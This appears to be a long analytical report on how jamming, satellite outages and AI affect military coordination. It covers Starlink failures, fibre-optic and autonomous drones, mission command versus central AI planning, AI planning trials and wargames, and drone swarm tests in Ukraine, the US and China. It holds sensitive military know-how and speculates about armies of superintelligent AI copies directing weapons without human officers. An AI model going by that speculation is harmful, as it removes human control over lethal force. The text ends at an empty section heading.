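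Even so, jamming has not defeated drones in general. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* finds that interference with control signals has not broken Ukraine's small-drone fleet because the drones' makers keep adapting, but that the video link is still a serious weakness for both sides. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst, told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary". AI copies could speed up this adaptation by immediately analysing an unfamiliar signal and sending the solution to every machine they could still reach. But if the solution required a new antenna or chip, they would have to wait for a factory to make it.

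### When the satellite link fails

Ukrainian units have relied on Starlink since 2022 to talk to each other and, later, fly long-range drones, partly because it is hard to jam. But it has failed several times without being jammed. In July 2025 a software failure shut down the network for about two and a half hours, as Protz (2025) reported in *Starlink back online overnight*. Drone crews flew combat missions without video. Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded a system that gathers video from thousands of crews, told Hunder (2025), in *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*, that without the internet the ability to fight was "practically gone". The Insider's *Starlink outage along front lines disrupts Ukrainian military operations* describes a second failure of about half an hour that September.

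Russian troops lost Starlink for political reasons. They had been using terminals imported through other countries, and by the end of 2025 they had fitted some to drones that could strike 80 kilometres behind the front (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). On 1 February 2026 SpaceX switched off every terminal in Ukraine that the Ukrainian defence ministry had not approved (The Star, 2026). *‘Don’t believe in fairy tales’* (Post, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian deputy battalion commander who could now intercept Russian drone pilots' messages because the pilots had gone back to radio.

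The Insider reported that the Russians could still communicate but made decisions more slowly and coordinated less well, especially when firing at moving targets behind the front. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 a day over the following week. That comparison may exaggerate the effect, since 1 February could have been unusually violent. But the slower decisions are good evidence that losing a communications link can damage coordination even when an army keeps all its soldiers and weapons.

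Ukraine had the same experience in October 2026, when its military version of Starlink stopped working on anything moving faster than about 160 kilometres an hour. The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026) reports that one corps described connections dropping for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 kilometres an hour. A drone at those speeds flies 300 to 670 metres before its pilot regains control. The corps cancelled some missions.

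Elon Musk said the US government set any such limits, while an unnamed White House source denied involvement, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026). The restriction lasted ten days but was back by 12 November, according to Zoria's *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky said some Russian jet-powered drones had hit their targets because Ukrainian interceptors were too slow to stop them, according to Meduza's *Zelensky says Starshield again being restricted at the front* (2026).

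An AI on board would have kept flying through a 20-second gap. But an army of AI copies that shared what they saw over a satellite network would still depend on whoever controlled that network. If a superintelligence built its own network, the enemy could attack the satellites and ground stations.

### Cables, navigation and target recognition

The simplest way to avoid jamming is to control a drone through a cable. A fibre-optic drone unspools a thin glass fibre as it flies, which carries the pilot's commands and the video. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses are now fibre-optic, up from about a fifth. *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (NV, 2026) reports that Russia has also been expanding its use of them, including a version of its Molniya drone that flies at a height of about 50 metres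 and is hard to detect. The National Guard would have little reason to put cables on most of its drones if radio control worked reliably.

The drone has to carry the cable, which reduces its range or the weight of its explosives. If the spool makes a hovering drone 30% heavier, it needs about 48% more power, so a battery that would last 30 minutes lasts about 20. The cable can also snag or break. It connects the drone to its pilot but not to other drones, so ten drones would have to share information through a hub behind them. If the enemy destroyed the hub, all ten would lose contact.

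Jamming can also disrupt navigation, because a drone that needs no pilot may still need satellite signals to find its way. *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Russia planned to fit its long-range Geran drones with 20-element antennas that resist jamming. Drones with these antennas would still need the satellite signal.

A drone can also navigate without satellites by measuring its own acceleration and turns and adding them up. In the simplest case, its sensors misread acceleration by a constant amount, and the error in its position grows with the square of the time. A drone that is 2 metres off course after one minute will be 200 metres off after ten. That could still be accurate enough to hit a city, but not a machine gun. The drone can correct the error by comparing camera images with a stored map, but fog, snow or heavy shelling can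 hide or destroy the landmarks it needs.

Onboard target recognition lets a drone finish its attack after the video link fails. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) reports that both armies have used drones whose AI can navigate, recognise targets and guide the drone to them. McAuliffe thinks hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly be fighting within a few years. These drones need better cameras and processors than simpler drones, and decoys can fool them. A drone that is out of contact may also miss important updates. If friendly troops capture a village, for example, it may still treat everyone there as an enemy.

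### Predicting the other copy instead of sending a message

People who think the limits are human have a good argument that jamming would matter less to copies of an AI that share a model and a plan. Each copy can work out what the others will do, so they need fewer messages. Information theory supports this, because a message has to carry only what the receiver could not already predict. A long series of reports on whether a road is clear needs an average of only 0.08 bits per report if the road is clear 99% of the time, compared with a full bit if it is clear half the time.

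Two machines approaching a farm from the east and the west could coordinate without a working radio if they shared a plan and could both see the farm. Suppose the plan is for the western machine to suppress a gun firing from the house while the eastern one advances, and for them to swap roles if the gun is in the barn. When a gun fires from the barn, each machine can take its role without any message. Two well-drilled human squads could do the same, but copies of the same AI could do it with far more complicated plans and without rehearsing them.

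Now suppose the eastern machine detects an enemy team waiting at the end of the ditch that the western machine is using. It can predict that the western machine will reach the ambush in 40 seconds, but cannot send a warning. If it stops suppressing the gun in the barn to fire at the ambush, that gun can shoot at the western machine, which is counting on the suppression. Although each machine understands exactly how the other reasons, the western one doesn't know about the ambush.

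The western machine might notice that the eastern one had changed its target and conclude that something was wrong. Copies should be very good at reading each other's actions. But the western machine could do this only if it could see or hear the eastern one, and it still would not know how many enemies were waiting or whether another route was safe.

Silence is also hard to interpret. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an ambush, and the eastern machine is certain to see one and send a warning. If jamming blocks one message in ten, the chance of an ambush given silence is about 2%. If jamming blocks nine in ten, the chance is still about 18%, so the western machine learns almost nothing from silence.

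The creeping barrage of the First World War also relied on prediction instead of messages, so it failed when something unexpected held up the infantry. AI copies could prepare plans for thousands of such events. They could also carry the same list of random numbers, so that they all chose the same road and an enemy couldn't guess which. But the enemy will look for events that no plan covers, and if it captures a working copy, it may be able to predict what the others will do.

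### What onboard autonomy leaves unsolved

Early evidence from the war in Ukraine suggests that autonomous guidance can get drones past jamming without restoring the accuracy that jamming takes away. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, said in December 2026 that Ukrainian jamming had stopped Shahed attack drones from using satellite guidance or radio control to hit targets in Kyiv. Drones with autonomous guidance still got through, but he said they were hitting the city "practically 'at random'", according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. Attacks on 2 December killed at least nine people. This is one official's judgement of the drones' accuracy, and a superintelligence would probably guide the same drones better.

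Better guidance takes computing power, which a small drone has little room for. If the full superintelligence needed a server drawing 10 kilowatts, a drone that used 500 watts to fly would need 21 times as much power, not counting the power needed to lift the server. It would have to carry a smaller model. A superintelligence in the rear could run that smaller model to predict the drone's actions, but the drone could not predict the superintelligence in the same way. Mutual prediction would work fully only between machines carrying the same model.

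A truck or armoured vehicle could power the full model and direct nearby machines over short links, which are harder to jam. But the enemy would have good reason to hunt for that vehicle, and its transmissions would help them find it. More efficient chips and models would ease the problem, perhaps enough to put a very capable AI on every machine, though it is uncertain how quickly that might happen.

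Even a drone with unlimited computing power would have only the information from its own sensors and any messages it received. If 28 drones divide the search of a battlefield equally and jamming cuts them off from each other, each can observe less than 4% of it. Every drone might still fly and shoot extremely well, but one that found a gap in the enemy's line could not alert the others.

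## Central control or mission command when coordination is cheap

An army can prepare for lost contact by letting its units decide more for themselves. Western armies call this mission command, in which commanders set the aim and their subordinates decide how to reach it. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), it is NATO's overall philosophy of command. AI could weaken or strengthen the case for mission command, depending on why armies delegate.

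### Why armies delegate

A headquarters can learn about the whole battle, but only once reports arrive, while a unit immediately sees its own part and little else. Suppose a company finds an undefended gap in the enemy line. Its report takes 20 minutes to reach an officer who can authorise an advance, the officer takes 10 minutes to decide, and the order takes 20 minutes to come back. The enemy has had 50 minutes to close the gap. A company commander who knew the aim and had permission to act could have advanced immediately, though perhaps without knowing that friendly artillery was about to shell the same ground.

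Commanders also have limited attention. Richards and Arrington explain in *The Machine Staff* (2026) that armies have staffs because no one person can absorb all the intelligence, supply figures and reports a commander needs. Each staff officer follows one part of the situation and passes judgements upwards. But staffs are hard to coordinate too. According to Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025), headquarters have grown to cope with air, space and information warfare, and now have "too many cooks in the kitchen".

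The military historian Martin van Creveld made the best-known argument for delegation in *Command in War* (1985). He described the history of command as a search for certainty that no technology had ended. More information takes longer to collect and process, and the enemy can change the situation in the meantime. Central control also tends to move uncertainty from one level to another. At the Somme, British headquarters could tell from the timetable where its troops ought to be, but the timetable left the troops unsure what to do when they met something unexpected.

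One of van Creveld's examples is Napoleon's victory over Prussia on 14 October 1806. Marshal Davout, with a single corps, beat the main Prussian army at Auerstedt while Napoleon fought some 20 kilometres away at Jena, believing that he faced the main army himself. The French could win despite Napoleon's mistake because his corps commanders could fight a battle without him. American commanders in Vietnam had far better communications and sometimes used them badly. While a company fought, its battalion, brigade and division commanders might each circle above it in a helicopter, asking its captain for information.

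Van Creveld concluded that an army facing more uncertainty can either process more information or divide the task into parts that each need less. He thought dividing the task had usually worked better. A superintelligence would be much better at processing information than any human staff, so the part of his argument about overloaded headquarters would not apply to it. It would still have to wait for reports, and the enemy could still change plans.

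### One planner for the whole army

If armies delegate mainly because commanders run out of attention, an AI that could attend to every unit would remove the main reason to delegate. Scharre and Patel both expect fewer layers of command for this reason. A single planner could attack in the north to draw the enemy's reserves away from the south, and shift its own guns from one sector to the other without having to persuade anyone to give them up.

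Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, predicts that AI will entirely control the decisive early battles of wars after 2030, and that any country insisting on human control or supervision will lose. The prediction assumes AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people. However, it is about machines replacing humans, not about whether control is centralized. A thousand AIs each running its own platoon would fit the prediction as well as a single AI general.

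Some governments want central control for political reasons. RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command* (2026) describes Chinese military researchers who favour mission command, although it conflicts with Beijing's preference for central political control. RAND expects that full adoption would make China's forces quicker, more adaptable and more resilient when communications fail, according to NGAUS's *China’s Military May Discard Its Rigid Command Structure*. A capable AI planner might give such a government some of that speed without delegating decisions. It would improve resilience less, because units that waited for orders would still stop when communications failed.

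A central headquarters is also an obvious target. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) quotes an American general who called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts". CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* says that China plans to disrupt American decision networks with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range strikes. An AI planner would be harder to destroy than a human staff, since backup copies could run in several places and take over immediately. The enemy would then have more reason to attack the links between the planner and its units. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to assume poor or no connectivity in most future operations.

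### Every unit as able as headquarters

Human armies keep difficult decisions at higher levels partly because good planners are scarce. A division has a large staff, while a platoon has a lieutenant and a few sergeants. If every platoon had a copy of the army's best planner, it could plan an attack, including the use of artillery and drones, that now takes a brigade staff to plan. The experts Breaking Defense interviewed in 2024 thought AI would help most by supporting initiative at the front.

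Delegation gets harder when units need the same resources. Wellington or Napoleon could let a subordinate fight a separate battle, but not take the army's last reserve without asking. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) raises this problem for cases where a junior commander's initiative requires troops from the reserve or a neighbouring unit.

For example, suppose ten units share one reserve company, and each has a 10% chance in any hour of finding a gap worth exploiting. In about 26% of hours, two or more units will want the reserve at once. Even a unit that judges its own gap perfectly might not know that a better one has opened elsewhere. The units could agree beforehand to call for the reserve only when a gap is exceptionally good, which would reduce clashes but leave the reserve idle in hours when the only gap is an ordinary one. To do better than that rule, somebody has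 to compare the units' reports.

### Why RAND expects a mixture

Burdette and colleagues concluded in their RAND report that mission command would survive AI. According to ScienceBlog's summary, they argue that the main constraint on command is information rather than the ability to think. AI makes both headquarters and the front better at using what they know, but they still know different things, so each should keep making the decisions for which it has the better information. If the ability to think were the main constraint, it would make sense for AI to push armies towards either one brilliant central general or swarms that decide everything for themselves.

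For example, a unit near a bridge might see the defenders leave. Headquarters does not know this, but it has learned that enemy tanks will reach the bridge by evening. If headquarters dictated the details, it might send the unit to a safer crossing further south. If the unit were left entirely to itself, it might cross and drive on, and the tanks would catch it in the open. Under mission command, headquarters tells the unit to secure by nightfall a crossing that it can hold against tanks. The unit sees that the bridge is free, crosses at once and digs in.

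The weak point in RAND's argument is that the difference in information between the front and headquarters depends partly on how much the front chooses to send. If every machine could send everything it saw to headquarters, the front would know almost nothing that headquarters didn't, and one planner could decide for everybody. If 1,000 machines each sent video at 2 megabits per second, they would produce 2 gigabits per second. A fibre network could carry that easily, but battlefield radios under jamming could not, so the machines would have to send only their conclusions and leave out details that might turn out to matter.

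Anyone who decides what to leave out of a report to a commander exercises some command. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that an AI agent gathering information for a commander determines what the commander can take into account by choosing which sources to consult. For example, a machine that reports "bridge clear" without mentioning fresh tyre tracks has made part of the decision about whether to cross. Full central control would therefore be difficult even for an army that wanted it, unless its communication links could carry nearly everything its machines observed.

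RAND's conclusion rests on reasoning, and how firmly it holds depends on the enemy. An army attacking a weak enemy that could not jam its radios might do well with much more central control, but one fighting an equal would probably have to delegate.

### What AI planners have done in trials

In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) in Las Vegas. They compared people using new AI tools with people working without them. In each experiment described here, six industry teams and one military team built the tools over two weeks.

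DASH 2, in July, was about choosing a weapon for an identified target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people did alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, about 300 per problem. They were about as accurate as the humans. Checking 6,000 solutions at 30 seconds each would take an officer 50 hours, so a commander who wanted the full benefit would have to let software make most of the choices too.

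In September, DASH 3 moved on to whole courses of action, such as how to get a bomber to its target with the right refuelling, jamming and escort. American, Canadian and British operators took part. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes, and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best reached 97%. But one operator described some of the AI plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point.

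The comparison somewhat favours the machines because it sets the best tool against typical human performance. Richards and Arrington add that the company behind the best tool had standardised the data, cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated written material into a usable form before the software received the problem. A real staff spends much of its time on this work. Even so, the gap is too large for these advantages to explain fully, and AI can almost certainly now plan some air operations much faster than people.

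These tests judged plans by whether they respected limits such as fuel and the available aircraft, not by whether they could beat an enemy who reacts. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers announced its effects themselves, for example by closing an airfield. Neither experiment involved infantry or compared one central planner with many local ones.

Faster planning can make delegation far more valuable in relative terms, because communication then accounts for most of the delay. Suppose a report takes two minutes to reach headquarters and an order takes two minutes to return. If planning takes 19 minutes, the whole process takes 23, and a unit that could plan equally well for itself would save only 17% of the time by not asking. If planning takes one minute, headquarters needs five minutes and the unit needs one, a saving of 80%. This advantage would almost vanish if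 the links were open and machines could report in a fraction of a second.

AI planning has already been tested in war. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the US military used AI to sort intelligence, prioritise targets and plan strikes in its war on Iran, where it hit more than 13,000 targets. Lacey says the campaign lasted 38 days, so the average was about 340 targets a day. By Lacey's account, the Maven system had made targeting five times as fast, and adding Anthropic's Claude made it another ten times faster. Yet Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that strategic air power failed again in Iran, even with AI. If that is right, it failed for some reason other than a lack of targets or plans. The campaign is weak evidence about ground combat, where the planner also has to get its forces across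 the field.

### How people used AI in wargames

Wilcox and Metcalf describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. Both used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

In the first exercise, on 1 July, students training as army strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the AI's opening recommendation. None of them discussed Taiwan, and the AI did not prompt them to. Wilcox and Metcalf take the AI's omission as evidence that generative AI, by its nature, cannot make the leaps needed in unprecedented situations. The exercise is weak support for such a broad claim, because the students missed Taiwan too, and neither the scenario nor their papers mentioned it.

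On 18 July, officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a game set in the Pacific. Organisers at first discouraged the team with AI from using it, because of problems in earlier experiments. When they allowed it, the team immediately asked the AI for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, and the players took thirty minutes to notice. Even then, one of them defended it: "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

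Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o was far weaker than the models of late 2026. A better planner would make fewer such mistakes, but people would then get less practice at catching them. The players in July already found it hard to drop a bad plan once they had started from it. An army commanded entirely by AI copies would avoid that problem, because no human officer would have to decide whether to trust the AI.

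The exercises do not show how an AI-run headquarters would perform in a long campaign. Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to find out by redesigning one real headquarters around AI. They would cut the part that produces information and largely keep the people who coordinate it and are accountable for the results. They also warn against cutting too many people, because spare staff help a headquarters keep working when a network link fails or a section chief is lost.

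### When subordinates are copies of the commander

According to War on the Rocks, the US Army's version of mission command requires competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, a clear statement of the commander's intent, orders that set aims, disciplined initiative and a willingness to accept risk. Human armies spend years building these qualities and can lose them when experienced officers die. Copies of an AI commander would have most of them from the start. They would share its doctrine and skill, and probably its errors, and they would read its orders as it intended and use their discretion much as it would.

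A commander's intent could also be much more detailed. A human commander keeps it to a few sentences so that frightened, tired people can remember it. A copy could store all the reasoning behind a plan, including how much each objective mattered. It might know that a bridge justified losing 30 machines before noon but only 10 afterwards, because the main force would have crossed by then. A copy cut off from headquarters could use those figures to decide whether to keep attacking. But if another unit captured a second bridge at ten o'clock, the isolated copy might still lose 30 machines taking a bridge that the army no longer needed.

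*Meaningful Human Command* questions whether all the principles of mission command can apply to machines. Wilcox and Metcalf say that automation cannot replace mission command, because good commanders have an emotional bond with their troops and sense what the troops can still do. This is a strong objection wherever AI commands people. It applies less to machine troops, which can report their remaining ammunition and battery charge and have no morale for a commander to misjudge.

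Even perfect copies would still have unequal information, and some military writers regard that as an asset. In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) base mission command on skilled units, a common ethos and way of fighting, and deliberately unequal information. They want detailed data to flow up from the field, and short statements of intent and a few relevant facts to flow down. They cite research finding that people's decisions improve with more information up to a point and then get worse.

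They propose that AI manage this in two stages. It would first turn raw video, messages and reports into structured records, such as one linking a vehicle to a place, time and unit. It would then extract only what each commander needed. In their opening scene, an intelligence officer near Bakhmut sees a single alert about a halted armoured column and requests a strike, while analysts at headquarters study a wider pattern that suggests a flank attack. They warn that the same visibility could tempt senior commanders to interfere in every small decision, which would undo the benefit.

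US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data* (2026) likewise argues that AI changes both the speed of thinking in mission command and who does it, spreading the work across a network of people and machines. On this view, an army should design the differences in what each part of the network knows, much as it designs its supply system.

Much of the benefit that Matei and Reed describe comes from sparing people an overload of information. The argument is weaker for copies of a superintelligence, which could read far more before their decisions suffered. An army might still keep its machines ignorant of plans in other sectors, even if the machines could easily understand those plans. A small machine has limited computing power, every long transmission helps the enemy find its sender, and the enemy can learn from a captured machine only what it holds.

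Hidden machines can receive radio messages from headquarters more safely than they can reply. Units could therefore have most of headquarters' information as well as their own observations, while headquarters would have much less information about them. This favours more delegation than human armies allow, at least for decisions that involve only a unit's own machines.

Identical copies of a superintelligence would still need one copy to choose between competing requests for shared reserves and artillery. Any copy that had received the same requests would make the same choice, so this would not require a senior officer with better judgement. The headquarters could be wherever the reports were collected, and another copy could take over elsewhere if the enemy destroyed it. But if jamming split the network in two, a copy on each side would receive only half the requests, and the two might order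 the same reserve to different places.

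## What coordinated groups of drones have achieved

Militaries can fly dozens of drones at once, and some already share information without a person relaying it. These drones are an early test of how much coordination between machines adds in battle. But officials and reporters call many large attacks "swarms" even when the drones don't communicate with each other, which makes it easy to mistake the effect of numbers for the effect of coordination.

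### Salvos, steered groups and swarms

Arquilla and Ronfeldt (2000), in *Swarming and the Future of Conflict*, proposed swarming as a new military doctrine. Small, dispersed units, called pods and clusters, would stay in contact and strike the enemy together from all directions. Their definition, which Spinuzzi (2005) quotes in *Reading :: Swarming and the Future of Conflict*, covers "dispersed, internetted units", which could be soldiers or robots. They thought swarming could work only if the units' information kept flowing, so jamming is a serious threat to it.

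People now use the word "swarm" for three different things. A salvo is many weapons launched to arrive together. They need not communicate in flight. In a steered group, one operator directs several drones, usually with software that plans their routes. In a true swarm, the drones adjust to one another. For example, if the enemy shoots down one drone, another takes over its target.

Most of today's drone "swarms" are groups that a human operator steers. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* describes current technology as "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" and finds that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine.

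The number of drones in the air is a poor guide to how they coordinate. Udinmwen's *China’s latest drone spectacle transformed the night sky* (2026) reports that a Chinese light show used 33,615 drones in June 2026, but such shows can be entirely pre-programmed. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) notes that drones following a synchronised plan can look like a swarm from the ground. An observer could tell the difference by checking whether the remaining drones change their behaviour when a few are destroyed.

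### What timing and adjustment can add

Suppose an air defence can stop 40 attackers at once and then needs a few minutes to reload. If 50 drones arrive together, 10 get through. If the same 50 arrive in five well-separated waves of 10, none do. A launch schedule is enough to make the drones arrive together, so they do not need to communicate with each other.

The gain depends on how close the defence is to its limit, since a defence that could stop 60 attackers at once would also stop all 50. *Multi-ship cooperative air defense model based on queuing theory* (2022) applies the mathematics of queues to missiles attacking a group of ships. In the model, fewer missiles get through if the ships can intercept them faster or from further away, or can fire more interceptors. Speed of interception matters more than range, but increasing either beyond a critical value is unnecessary.

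Drones that adjust to one another can do better than a schedule. Suppose 20 drones attack 10 targets, each drone has a 50% chance of surviving the defences, and one hit destroys a target. The average result depends on how the drones choose their targets:

| How the drones choose | Targets destroyed |
|---|---|
| Each picks a target at random | 6.4 |
| A planner assigns two drones to each target before launch | 7.5 |
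| The surviving drones divide the targets among themselves | 9.1 |

The planner's method wastes drones because both drones sent to one target may survive while both sent to another are lost. Drones that can communicate avoid this waste if the losses happen early enough for the survivors to change course. If jamming blocks their communication, they can fall back on the planner's assignments and destroy an average of 7.5 targets.

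An attacker can get the same improvement by buying more drones. With assignments fixed before launch, it would take about 36 drones to destroy 9.1 targets. In this example, drones that can adjust their assignments after launch are worth buying only if each costs less than about 1.8 times as much as a drone that can't.

### American tests

Early researchers had trouble controlling even a few drones. RUSI's history of the subject describes experiments at MIT in 2006 that took weeks to plan, in which a ground computer fed data to a small number of drones. A 2007 study predicted that one person could never reliably control more than five vehicles, even perfectly autonomous ones. By 2015, researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School could control 50 drones from one ground station. In late 2016, American fighter jets released about 100 small Perdix drones in a demonstration.

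On 8 January 2026, the US military used drones carrying live explosives to attack simulated targets at Camp Blanding in Florida. According to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026), one operator commanded the group, and a lead drone guided three others to a column of inflatable tanks. The explosions were almost simultaneous. An official did not specify whether the drones had used AI. Auterion (2026), the company whose software the drones appear to have used, says three drones destroyed three targets. The tanks could not shoot, jam or hide, and nobody compared the result with that of three pilots each flying one drone.

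InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Bloomberg article, reports that Auterion later flew five quadcopters against a working Cold War tank on a farm in Maryland. The operator chose five points on the tank in the lead drone's video and pressed one button. The drones, which carried chalk instead of explosives, flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the side of the tank one after another. The operator had already divided the work between them, so this was a steered group with automatic guidance at the end. Auterion has also controlled two groups of 11 drones each.

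Companies and the Pentagon are now attempting harder tasks. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Swarm Forge programme required groups of at least four drones, with technology from several makers, to be able to complete whole missions autonomously. In a trial in June, the drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some flagged white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the operating area as targets, and human commanders refused to approve the attacks.

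An official thought the software had fallen back on earlier training, in which it learned to recognise white Toyota pickups in the desert. Drones with the same training would probably make the same mistake, so better communication between them would not correct it.

Lockheed Martin (2026) tested a group of drones that had to react to an opponent. Radar detected an incoming swarm, and a truck launched defensive drones that formed a three-dimensional wall in the swarm's path. When the attackers split up or accelerated, software recalculated the defenders' positions and moved the wall. The wall remained effective after two drones temporarily lost contact. The trial is good evidence that drones can rearrange themselves under such conditions. It is weaker evidence that they could stop a real attack, because the company reports that the defenders could lock onto attackers but doesn't report how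 many they intercepted.

### Chinese demonstrations

In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that one soldier had controlled more than 200 drones in a test by the National University of Defense Technology. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch*, say the system allocated tasks automatically and could switch between reconnaissance, diversion and strikes.

CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) shows a second system, Atlas, finding a command vehicle among three similar-looking targets and striking it. One Atlas vehicle carries 48 drones, and one operator can control up to 96. The vehicle launches a drone every three seconds, so launching all 48 takes 2 minutes and 21 seconds. If they fly at 100 kilometres an hour, the first is almost 4 kilometres ahead of the last. To arrive together, the early drones have to circle or take a longer route, which uses some of their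 range.

China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), whose logo appears on the Atlas launch vehicle, has warned against judging drone swarms by how impressive they look. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports that CETC considers groups of identical drones a mature technology, but says more work is needed on combining different kinds of machine, detecting small targets in cluttered surroundings and adapting tactics to an opponent. Combined arms on the ground requires all three, but demonstrations so far have mostly coordinated aircraft with other aircraft.

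### Groups of drones in Ukraine

Ukraine has used software in combat that comes closer to true swarming. With Styx, made by Swarmer, an operator sets the mission and target area. The drones can then divide reconnaissance and strikes among themselves, change routes and respond to losses. Militarnyi mentions groups of three, eight and 25 drones, and says combat use is still on a small, tactical scale.

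Swarmer's Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, explain that the company's software works out which drone is best placed to continue a mission from each one's location, payload and chance of survival. A human confirms the target. They report that the software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. That is impressive evidence that it works under jamming, but the total counts missions rather than hits and does not separate groups from drones flying alone. Drones also commonly operate autonomously without coordinating. Auterion says drones with its technology have carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, where they attack individually.

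The clearest measured benefit is in carrying supplies. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports that the 108th assault battalion, known as the Da Vinci Wolves, doubled its cargo deliveries within a month of adopting group control. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator switches between them with one click and takes manual control only in the last minutes of each flight.

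This saves pilots' time. If a flight takes 30 minutes and needs a pilot for only the last five, one pilot could in principle handle six drones by staggering their arrivals. The battalion may also have received more drones or had better weather that month, so the software may not account for the whole increase. But the result supports the view that human attention limits what an army can do. The gain did not require the drones to adjust to one another.

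Russia has used cooperating drones to help a human pilot. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes a September strike on a business centre in Kyiv, in which one jet-powered drone hit the building while another circled nearly 3 kilometres up, filming the attack and relaying signals. Chains of such drones can pass a pilot's commands and the returning video far beyond the range of a single radio. A person in Russia or near the front does the steering.

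Ground robots have faced a harder test. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Russian drones defeated the attack. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* lists robots with grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons and explosive charges.

The assault by 28 ground robots was a useful test of whether robots could replace infantry, and this time they could not. It was a weak test of mass, because 28 machines are few against a defence with plentiful drones. Axe argues that the next 28 might get through, since Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. It is unclear whether better coordination would have saved the first 28. They might have attacked from more directions at once, but they would still have been slow vehicles visible to faster aircraft.

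### The air-base raid and the Shahed attacks

On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked Russian strategic air bases with 117 first-person-view drones that it had positioned deep inside Russia. People piloted the drones with some help from autopilots and machine vision. RUSI calls the operation "swarm-like" because of this automation, but the drones did not act as a collective. The raid succeeded because planners spent 18 months choosing targets, deceiving the Russians and moving the drones within reach. A superintelligence might be extremely good at such planning, which would not require any new way of coordinating machines in flight.

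Russia's mass attacks with Shahed drones are salvos in which each drone generally follows its own assigned route. Russia varies the routes and altitudes and mixes in decoys, so that defenders have too many tracks to follow and waste ammunition on drones without warheads. Militarnyi finds no public evidence that hundreds of Shaheds choose targets together or reorganise after losses.

The average Russian wave grew from about 100 drones and missiles in 2022 to nearly 300 in 2025, according to CSIS's *The New Salvo War*. According to CSIS's *Russia Conducts Largest Air Attack on Ukraine to Date*, Russia launched around 200 Shaheds a week in September 2024 and more than 1,000 a week by March 2025, while Ukraine kept stopping about 80–85% of them. If Ukraine stopped 82.5% throughout, the number getting through would have risen from about 35 a week to about 175, in proportion to the number launched.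 There is no sign in these figures that larger attacks had overwhelmed the defence.

A drone that gets past the defence does not necessarily hit its target. The Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025) counts 7,974 drones launched between 1 March and 12 May, of which 999, or 12.5%, hit their targets. Ukraine shot down at least 4,188, and 2,785 disappeared in the area of operations.

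Saturation seems to have become more important that summer. Euromaidan Press cites a Financial Times report that Russia had tripled its drones' success rate. Yasir Atalan, an analyst at CSIS, credited larger attacks, which saturated Ukraine's defences, and drones that flew higher, and said the defences themselves had not become worse. Flying higher would help a single drone too, so not all of the improvement came from drones arriving together.

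Other evidence also suggests that size matters most in very large attacks. CSIS's *Breaking Down Russian Missile Salvos* finds that a weapon's speed and type best explain whether Ukraine stops it. The number launched has a small effect, except perhaps in salvos of more than about 150 missiles. RUSI, however, cites evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones are less efficient than smaller ones, and suggests that better mission-planning software would help. A huge salvo may saturate the defence and still waste many drones if its planners cannot schedule them well. An AI planner could probably reduce that waste even if the drones themselves carried no AI.

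### Guns, interceptors and microwaves

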